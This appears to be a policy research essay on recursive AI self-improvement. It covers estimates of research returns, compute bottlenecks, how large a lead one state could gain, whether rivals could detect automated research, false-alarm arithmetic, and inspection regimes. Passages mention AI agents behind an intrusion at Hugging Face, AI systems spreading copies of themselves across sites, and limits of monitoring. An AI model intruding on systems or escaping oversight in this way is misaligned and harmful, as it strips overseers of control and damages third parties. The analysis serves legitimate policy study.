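Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. One laboratory reaches that level in one year and the other in nine, although their software differs in efficiency by no more than a factor of two during the first six months. At r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 18 months. No laboratory could achieve that, so something the model omits must eventually slow progress.

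In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good that an explosion need not follow, because good ideas may get harder to find more quickly than AI systems improve at finding them. Lermen's model in effect sets r at 1, which gives ten doublings in 20 months. He assumes that AI researchers overcome every bottleneck, but acknowledges that others think the bottlenecks could prevent an explosion.

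### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year. They base the figure for effort on staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips, which both grew at about that rate. That puts r at about 1, the value at which the model's behaviour changes.

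The estimate changes a lot with its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one study that counts every stage of building a model and finds efficiency gains of tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. Another study, which looks only at the first stage of training, finds gains of 2.5-fold a year in the largest models and 1.5-fold in small ones, which would lower r to about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

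Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The ranges extended from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of effort and results behind these estimates are very imperfect. Whitfill also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent. Together, they rule out neither column of the table above.

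### Would experiments hold it back?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require chips, and the simple model leaves this out. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of artificial researchers rises a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same, each has a hundredth of the computing power to work with.

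The main dispute about how quickly AI could improve itself is whether a lack of computing power would slow the process. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case that software improvements alone could drive further improvements. Chan and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett among those who think a shortage of computing power could dampen the acceleration. Chan and colleagues themselves consider at least some speed-up plausible, but regard the effects of automation as uncertain.

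How much faster automated research would go depends mainly on how easily extra thought can replace extra computing power. A laboratory with plenty of automated researchers could design each experiment more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small trials. Sceptics reply that an idea that works in a small model often still has to be tested in a large one, and that no amount of thought can replace that test.

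In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express this as the elasticity of substitution between thought and computing power, which measures how readily a laboratory can swap one for the other. If it is above 1, thought can largely replace computing power, and the simple model's rule that research accelerates when r is above 1 still holds. If it is below 1, research effort has a limit however many AI researchers the laboratory adds. Research could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

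With an elasticity of 1, which lies between these cases, research effort grows with the number of researchers raised to a power equal to labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a share of one third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling of S would then take 41 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings would take about 150 months instead of 12.6. For the doublings to get shorter at that value of r, labour's share would have to exceed 83 per cent.

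A bottleneck this strong would still allow a large initial jump, like the tenfold speed-up in the earlier cube-root example, but it would keep the jump from compounding. A state that fears a monopoly has reason to worry whether or not the jump compounds, since a single jump might be enough to create a monopoly.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that time researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computing power. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have shifted heavily towards it. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which favours an explosion.

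The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. If a company has ten times the computing power for research but its best model is also ten times as large, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up research.

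They do not claim to know which version is right. Their weakest data are on research computing, which they assumed to be a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but they say the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

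More efficient software does not remove the second version of the bottleneck. It makes experiments cheaper but also makes the largest model more powerful for the same money, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same. A laboratory could get past this limit only by learning more from small experiments. If AI researchers were much better than people at predicting how a large model would behave from one a thousandth of the size, the ceiling would rise accordingly. Neither estimate shows whether they would be, because Whitfill and Wu's data rest on the assumption that people did the research.

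Chips also seem likely to stay important because algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large models, as the gap between 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold yearly gains indicates. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only while the laboratory has enough computing power to use them, so recursive improvement on a fixed set of chips would stall. But they also offer the less restrictive explanation that researchers worked on methods for large models because companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for different improvements and found them.

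### From speed to a lead

A lead grows by the difference between how much progress each side makes. Suppose a state is four months ahead, at the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead, and its main laboratory then runs at ten times the normal pace for six months. The laboratory makes 60 months of ordinary progress while its rival makes six, so the state's lead grows to 4 + 60 − 6, or 58 months.

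At one doubling every eight months, 58 months of software progress is about seven doublings. The leader could match its rival's best system with roughly a 150th of the computing power, a gap too large for the rival to close by buying chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time and shows the lead after six months, measured in months of ordinary progress.

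| Assumption | Lead |
|---|---|
| Ten times the normal pace for six months | 58 |
| Twice the normal pace for six months | 10 |
| Ten times the normal pace for three months, then normal | 31 |
| Starts at ten times, then slows because experiments hold it back as in the one-third example | 31 |
| Growth model, r = 1.2, first doubling in two months | 25 |
| Growth model, r = 0.7, first doubling in two months | 17 |
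| Rival starts its own tenfold speed-up four months after the leader | 40 |
| Rival obtains half of the leader's extra results | 31 |
| Rival copies everything, one month late | 10 |

In most rows the leader is still years ahead, or nearly so. Over six months, the starting pace matters most. The return to research matters less, and a rival might find leads of 25 and 17 months equally alarming. After a year, the same two cases give leads of 66 and 22 months.

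Progress in AI also comes from chips, which recursive software improvement would not speed up directly. Lermen combines the eight-month halving for software with a seven-month doubling of the world's AI computing capacity, and finds a combined doubling time of 3.7 months. If software alone went ten times faster, the combined pace would rise only about fivefold. The figure in the first row of the table would then fall from 58 months to about 29.

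Copying by a rival shrinks the lead more than anything else in the table except a much slower recursion. A rival that steals each new model and method a month after the leader has it will always be a month behind. But at ten times the normal pace, a month brings ten months of ordinary progress, so even very good espionage would leave a larger gap than the rival started with. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can also run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen AI researchers.

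A rival could also automate its own research. If it reached the starting point four months after the leader, it would stay four months behind, but the gap in software efficiency would depend on r. In the growth model with r = 1.2, the leader's software would be about 4 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival began, and 19 times as efficient eight months later. With r = 0.7, it would be about 3 times as efficient at first and less than twice as efficient eight months later. A state that expected r to be low could therefore respond to a rival's recursion by starting its own, but if it expected r to be high, it would know that starting second meant falling further behind.

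None of these figures measures military power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They expect any near-term acceleration to be mainly in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A laboratory could then be five years ahead in designing algorithms but hardly ahead in building drones or submarines. That would make a strategic monopoly less likely. It would not remove the danger of a cyberweapon, because a program either breaks into a network or fails, and AI systems can learn quickly from such tests.

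### Was automation speeding up AI progress in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists and researchers at METR, made the most careful attempt to find out whether AI was already speeding up its own development. They asked when progress would accelerate even if laboratories added no staff or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score.

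Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so those points have to double research productivity to keep the pace steady. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to raise productivity by about 15 per cent (nearer 17 if the gains compound). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

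They estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about twelvefold.

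The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be under 5 per cent a point. Research as a whole should also gain less than engineers' own tasks, since engineering is only part of the work.

Even so, the conclusion that the loop was too weak is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to between 7 and 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, so recent gains may have been larger. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gains are increasing,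 and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The calculation also describes laboratories in which people still do much of the work. Human time is one of the bottlenecks that weaken the loop, and full automation would remove it. The loop could therefore be too weak in 2026 but strong enough as soon as a laboratory fully automated its research, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments became the main constraint.

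Other measures from inside the companies point to much more activity but not yet to much faster progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but the company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. If both reports are right, either writing code was not holding research back or much of the extra code was worth little.

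OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests its researchers find AI far more useful than before. The increase also means research effort may have risen sharply. If progress did not speed up to match, the return to research effort is lower than the older data imply.

AI systems seem to have improved at the judgement that research requires, though the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones (Si et al., 2025) and another that found weaknesses in AI systems' judgement and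 execution (Trehan and Chopra, 2026). In AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such test questions differ from the problems of training a real model.

Such uneven progress could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might rapidly improve one part of the software until another part, which it cannot improve, limits the whole. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. A spurt could still give a state a useful lead, but the spurt would end even if rivals did nothing.

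Some of the most prominent warnings are forecasts rather than measurements. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's November lectures, summarises him as expecting much faster gains within a year or two, "as AI starts automating AI research the way it already has maths". The comparison with mathematics is useful but may make rapid progress look too likely, since an AI system can check a proof without the weeks on thousands of chips that an AI experiment can require. Christiano also thinks that systems could be far more capable within six to 12 months. That would be hard to reconcile with the weak feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, unless the loop strengthened very quickly.

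The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others estimates the supply of labour, meaning how many artificial researchers one developer's chips could support. The dispute over computing power is instead about whether those researchers would have enough of it to do their work.

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked specialists and forecasters with a strong record how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. The specialists gave it a median chance of 20 per cent, and the forecasters gave it 8 per cent. These estimates predate the evidence from 2026 and would probably be higher now. A threefold acceleration is much less than the tenfold one that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

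### Signs that the loop has closed

The clearest sign would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while staff, chips and data grew no faster than before. Faster progress alone would not be enough, because a company that triples its spending should improve faster whether people or AI systems do the research. A high degree of automation would not be enough either, because AI systems could do all the research at a laboratory where r was 0.7, and each doubling would still take longer than the last.

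Outsiders lack most of the data for this test. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research, and only uncertain estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024. They ask companies to publish both, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on how computing power is divided and on the capital share. This would supply some of the missing data.

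Experiments could help settle the dispute over computing power before anyone fully automates a laboratory. A company could randomly give some teams more AI researchers and others more chips, and see which made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version in which research managers are asked how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers achieved almost nothing without more chips, recursive improvement would probably be slow.

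Fast recursive improvement would be hard to recognise at first, even with good data. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 11 per cent less time than the last, while the best estimate of the ordinary doubling time ranges from 5 to 14 months. If the first doubling took two months, the fourth would take about six weeks. Observing all four doublings would take nearly seven months, and by then the laboratory's software would be 16 times as efficient as at the start.

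## Whether a rival could detect it, and in time to act

Even a laboratory whose AI systems were rapidly improving their successors might need months of its own data to confirm it. A foreign government would have to reach the same judgement with far less data, and early enough to act. The change would also be hard to see from outside, since a company can hand the last research decisions made by people to AI systems without adding chips, constructing buildings or dismissing staff.

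### What an outsider could see

An intelligence service would have to infer the handover from its side effects, and each of these has ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What else could explain it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power moves from customers to internal use | A large training run, more safety research, weak sales | Rough estimates, based on spending |
| High, steady power draw | More customers, overnight jobs, ordinary training | The total, but not its purpose |
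| Fewer researchers | Lack of money, a change of strategy | Fair estimates from LinkedIn and job adverts |
| Spending shifts from salaries to machines | Larger training runs, dearer chips | Little, unless the company reports it |
| The best models stay unreleased | Safety tests, government orders, a planned launch | Sometimes that a better model exists, rarely how much better |
| Sudden secrecy | Protecting trade secrets, fear of spies | The silence itself |
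| Reports from insiders | Rumours, grudges, deliberate deception | Only what the informant knows |

The movement of computing power is probably the most direct sign in the first six rows. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing a company's internal use of its models with its customers' use, which helps to separate automation from the company's general growth. But the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to AI coding rose a hundredfold while people still directed the research, so even a very large shift does not prove a recursion.

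Secrecy alone is a poor sign that a company is close to fully automating AI research. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their main training runs in 2024, long before any of them was close to full automation. An analyst who treated that silence as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

Outsiders can measure or estimate six of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Chan and colleagues recommend estimating two of these, headcount and the use of computing power, from public sources. Outsiders can also run research tests, misalignment tests and team trials on any model they have access to, and estimate computing efficiency from published results. The other eight need the laboratory's cooperation: oversight tests, staff surveys, major decisions, researchers' time, defects, subversion incidents, capital share and permission lists. These eight include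 the metrics that come closest to showing who runs the research, so outsiders can learn roughly what a company's AI could do and what resources the company has, but not what the company lets the AI decide.

According to Fist and colleagues, US law does not require AI companies to disclose most of the information that would reveal how far they have automated their research. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, which would inform the US government but not China's. Fist and colleagues also want US intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor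 computing power without the other country's help.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reviews 28 ways to check whether a state is keeping to limits on AI research. It concludes that whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find a secret project. It suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

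Automation gradually reduces the number of people who could tell a rival state about a project. If each person who knows about it had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of telling a foreign government, a project with 1,000 researchers would almost certainly have at least one leak in a year, while one with 20 people would have a less than 10 per cent chance. A rival's best opportunity to learn about fully automated AI research from an insider may therefore come during the handover, when hundreds of researchers know that AI systems have taken over their work and some expect to lose their jobs.

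### Why a research datacentre looks like any other

Whether an AI model is planning a research experiment or repairing a customer's program, an outside observer sees a large datacentre that uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Both tasks are inference, the running of a finished model, in which chips read a request and produce text and code piece by piece.

A data center running research agents may look slightly different to a rival from one serving customers. Customer traffic crosses the public internet and tends to follow the working day, while research agents could work through the night and exchange most of their data inside the building. But a company can run research on the same chips while customers sleep, and the total load would then look like that of a popular service. Automated research also involves experiments, many of which are training runs, but every leading laboratory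 does those anyway.

Someone with access to the chips could learn more. Scher describes software that classifies a chip's work by its power draw, its memory use and the organisation using it, much as cloud companies look for customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. Such software might distinguish training from inference, but Scher doubts that it could enforce most realistic definitions of forbidden research. It would be even less useful for detecting full automation, because a chip draws the same power whether a scientist or an AI system ordered the experiment.

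A state could also hide the research in a smaller building. If Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors are right that one developer's chips could support millions of artificial researchers, a hundredth of those chips could still support tens of thousands. Those researchers would have little computing power left for experiments, which might slow them badly. But Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster of that size. To test its ideas at full scale, though, the project would eventually need a bigger datacentre, which is easier to find.

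### Would the early stages be slow enough to notice?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states cannot see enough for MAIM to work, for four reasons. Chips, datacentres and computing power are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track. Rivals would have to watch many laboratories at many sites, including at least a dozen in the United States. Finally, the spying that MAIM relies on could provoke a rival, which cannot easily tell whether a spy is there to monitor its research or to steal it.

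Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost far less to develop than leading American models. He quotes a report that the model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is good evidence that a government watching chips can miss an advance in methods, but weaker evidence that it would miss fully automated AI research, which would probably use a great many chips for months.

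In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects arguments for and against MAIM without endorsing all of them. One supports the contrary view, that an intelligence explosion would be slow enough for China to detect and respond to, especially in its early stages, while an American company was still scaling up its automated research. AI progress has been fairly steady, so a sudden jump would be surprising, and American laboratories probably can't keep Chinese spies out. Delaney also points out that very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage, in which case China would have less need to detect it.

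Evidence from 2026 supports Delaney on the approach to full automation. Anthropic disclosed how quickly Claude was taking the lead in its research, and OpenAI announced a target date for an automated researcher. A rival that follows such announcements should know roughly when a recursion might become possible. But the companies published this voluntarily and would have good reason to stop if they thought it might provoke an attack.

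Arnold's argument is stronger on the moment when people leave the research process, since their departure might not change any of the published figures by much. Even a laboratory can be slow to learn what its AI systems are doing. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to reporting that Fist and colleagues cite.

A government can also see the evidence and not believe it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They might dismiss an accurate report of recursive self-improvement in the United States as marketing, and more data might not persuade them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that experts interpret the same evidence through different assumptions about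 how AI research works, so an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Arnold thinks China could detect a rival's automated AI research more easily than the United States could, because security at American laboratories is lax and the Chinese state faces fewer limits on surveillance at home. American analysts can at least study the models that Chinese companies release openly. If he is right, the United States, which is more likely to start a recursion first, is also easier to watch.

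### A false alarm in numbers

Arnold warns that a state could raise a false alarm as well as miss a real recursion. In his example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington concludes that China is racing to superintelligence.

A hypothetical example shows how most alarms could be false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's laboratory is running a recursion, and that the intelligence service would notice 80 per cent of real recursions but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of laboratories that were not running one. In 1,000 such cases, the service would notice 40 of the 50 recursions and raise 95 false alarms over the other 950 laboratories. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be real.

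Whether a 30 per cent chance justifies an attack depends on what the government might lose by attacking. In the earlier example of sabotage that works half the time and brings small losses, the break-even point was a 20 per cent chance of the feared harm. If every recursion led to that harm, the government would do better to attack whenever the alarm sounded, although seven out of ten attacks would hit a laboratory that had not started a recursion. If sabotage might start a war, the same alarm would be far too weak to justify it.

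Reducing false alarms would make a rival's alarms more reliable than catching every recursion would. If its intelligence service caught every recursion but raised just as many false alarms, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 30 to 34 per cent. If the service still missed a fifth of recursions but cut its false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent, that chance would rise to 81 per cent. A laboratory that is not running a recursion can help lower the false-alarm rate by letting others see how it works, which gives it a reason of its own to be open.

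A second, independent sign would also help. If it were as reliable as the one in the example, the two together would raise the chance of a real recursion to about 77 per cent. But many of the signs have common causes. A successful company uses more power, buys more chips and guards its secrets more closely, whether people or AI systems do its research, so an analyst who counted these as three separate warnings would be far too confident.

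Watching more laboratories makes a false alarm more likely. If a rival watches a dozen, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Nobody knows the real rates, because there has not yet been a case of fully automated AI research to test the warning signs against. An intelligence service therefore could not tell its president with much confidence whether an alarm meant a 10 per cent or an 80 per cent chance that a laboratory had fully automated its research.

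### Days, months or years

Detection is useful only if a rival still has time to respond. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks predicted that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He and Khoja later wrote that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They say Abecassis fears it could take only days to weeks. Abecassis's own essay gives no figure, but says that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond.

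The table compares these durations with two response times. A very well-prepared government might take about a month: two weeks to confirm a recursion, one week to decide and one to act. The slower government takes six months, as in the earlier breakout example.

| Length of recursion | Time left after a one-month response | Time left after a six-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | None |
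| Three months | Two months | None |
| One year | 11 months | Six months |
| Three years | 35 months | 30 months |

If Abecassis's fear is right, neither government could respond in time, and a threat that depended on detecting a recursion would fail. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take years, both governments would have ample time to respond. At the short end of their range, the outcome would depend on how quickly a government could act.

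A rival may have to act before the recursion ends, because the builder's AI systems could become good enough at cyberdefence to protect the project, or spread copies of themselves over many sites, well before anyone would call them superintelligent. If the recursion speeds up, as in the growth model with r = 1.2, most of the gains come late, so stopping a year-long recursion halfway through would prevent most of them. If research instead jumped to a higher speed and then slowed for lack of computing power, much of the new lead would already exist by the halfway point.

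A government can respond faster by planting malicious code in a rival's systems beforehand, or by deciding in advance what would trigger an attack. Both save weeks but leave fewer chances to discover a mistake. In the example above, a second independent sign raised the chance that the alarm was real from 30 to 77 per cent. If that sign took two months to appear, a government facing a three-month recursion would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and probably acting too late.

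Arnold, like Mazarr, worries about the pressure to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja's graduated responses, which start small and early, partly relieve that pressure. A 30 per cent chance that another state has fully automated its AI research might justify a warning or minor sabotage, though it could not justify a missile strike. Asking for an inspection would be the least dangerous response.

### Threatening a rival to see inside

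*Superintelligence Strategy* expects threats to make such inspections possible, because a state that fears an attack on its datacentres would let inspectors in to show that the datacentres are harmless. MIRI objects that this is circular. A state's threat will work only if the state can monitor the red line, but monitoring this one requires the access that the threat is meant to secure. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI thinks that would be unprecedented and notes that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

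Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual approach in which states begin with their own espionage and sabotage and later add inspections. This answers part of the objection that detection is unreliable, because even imperfect spying can support some deterrence. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival has fully automated its AI research can reasonably demand an inspection. But it could infer little from a refusal, because a laboratory that has not automated its research also has secrets to protect.

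Delaney notes that those who prefer MAIM to an American race could recommend that American laboratories not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But a spy who can read a laboratory's research records may also be able to copy its models. China might then steal the models to rejoin the race instead of sabotaging the leader. Theft would be safer than sabotage for both countries in the short run, but it would leave two states racing with the same systems.

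### What inspectors could learn about who does the research

If the rival agrees to inspections, several methods could supplement the interviews and whistleblowers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and they would provide different information.

Inspectors could count chips to confirm where they are, and re-run a computing job to confirm that it happened as its owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes both checks, and assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars to defeat them. Neither check would show who ordered the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that some checks would not reveal large AI systems that a state never makes public, including those it uses for unsafe research.

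Filters that read AI models' output could come closer to detecting fully automated research. Companies already use them to catch customers who misuse their models, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filter covered all the relevant chips would be much harder, and users might disguise the work. Even a perfect filter would show only that an AI model was doing research, which the leading laboratories openly admit, and not whether a person had chosen the project.

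To tell whether people still direct a laboratory's research, inspectors would need its permission lists, the instructions its AI systems received, and interviews with the people supposedly in charge. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and reasoning, which makes that work easier to audit than a person's. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. An inspector with full access might therefore find it easier to trace a decision in an automated laboratory than in one where scientists make decisions in unrecorded conversations.

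This kind of access has precedents. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and allows any member state to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used that last power, which suggests that a right to inspect may be less useful in a crisis than the treaty text implies. For a recursion lasting a few months, inspectors already on site would be far more useful than a team that had to negotiate entry.

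Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. Scher suggests checking large training runs for undeclared methods, and testing new models for gains that known methods can't explain. These checks would make it harder for a hidden laboratory to scale up its discoveries in a monitored datacentre. Both work only after the research has succeeded, so they would give late warning of a recursion, and neither would work if the state also trained its models in secret.

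According to Scher, interviews, whistleblower channels and ordinary intelligence gathering would be straightforward to introduce, while checks on how chips are working still need considerable development. The methods that are ready depend mostly on people who know what is going on, and there would be few such people if AI research were fully automated.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute as a warning for agreements on AI. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific calculations.

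If there were ten suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb, inspecting three at random would give a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 70 per cent chance. Seven inspections would also have given American visitors more than twice as many opportunities to look around Soviet territory. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

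Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. A state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. This problem would be severe under MAIM. Inspectors would have to see how a laboratory does its research to confirm that people direct it, and they would have to learn where the chips are, which would tell the rival where to strike.

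Better technology would not necessarily ease the problem. Daley expects improved AI analysis to help inspectors catch violations, but also to let them infer more secrets from the same records. The inspected state would then want to release less, and opponents of the agreement at home could use the resulting uncertainty to demand more access. Some proposed chips could prove cryptographically how their owners had used them without exposing a training run's details. Such proofs would help verify a limit on the size of training runs, but they would not show whether a person had chosen to start one.

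A modest agreement could require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare those records with lists of chips. This would not reveal who had designed the models. But if AI systems were designing their successors, each new generation would probably need a large training run, so increasingly frequent declarations would be a useful warning.

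Daley's agreement depends on both states valuing warning more than surprise. He acknowledges that a leading state would have no incentive to take part if it expected a large and lasting advantage. A government that believed in a fast recursion would therefore have the most reason to want its rival inspected and, if it were ahead, the least reason to accept inspection itself. The two sides could agree most easily while neither was sure that a recursion would work or who would start one first. If they followed the example of 1963, they would limit chips and training runs, which they could check, and leave out who does the research.

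## How Washington and Beijing have treated automated research so far

Inspections and threats of sabotage will restrain automated research only if governments regard it as dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that governments will, because a rival's fully automated AI research would threaten their survival. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight to recognize the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states need little foresight, since intelligence services can act under their ordinary mandate.

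In 2026, the leading American AI companies publicly reported how far they had automated their research, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, in May, September and November. As far as outsiders knew, no laboratory had started a recursion, so the two governments' conduct can show whether they noticed the danger and prepared for it, but not whether they would attack.

Delaney has put numbers on the prediction, treating China as the threatened state. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but Delaney distinguishes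 awareness of the danger from willingness to attack, which the dispute over foresight tends not to do. He expects China to become more aware of the danger as AI's effects become visible, but is less sure that its officials could bring themselves to attack, even if they found the logic convincing.

### What China's state security minister fears

An intelligence service mostly collects what its leaders consider important, so the argument based on its ordinary mandate works only if those leaders consider automated research important. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published two accounts of his worries in 2026.

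The first appeared in April in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to Trivium China (2026), he identified six kinds of threat: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. His remarks on AI concerned war, and he pointed to its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran for tasks such as combining intelligence and recognising targets.

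Chen wrote about AI again in September, in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He described deepfakes that spread political rumours, foreign spies who use AI to gather state secrets, and AI systems that find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards.

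The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* summarises the same article differently, as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Party control. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Direct quotations from Chen in the NDTV Profit report suggest that he worries mainly about what hostile people will do with AI. He does not discuss AI systems that do AI research in either report.

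Chen's articles support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, that a security service evidently treats a rival's AI as its concern. But he sees the threat in forms his ministry already knows, such as propaganda, espionage and hacking. Even the monopoly he fears is far from a strategic one, since it covers standards and technology, and a state can respond by developing its own.
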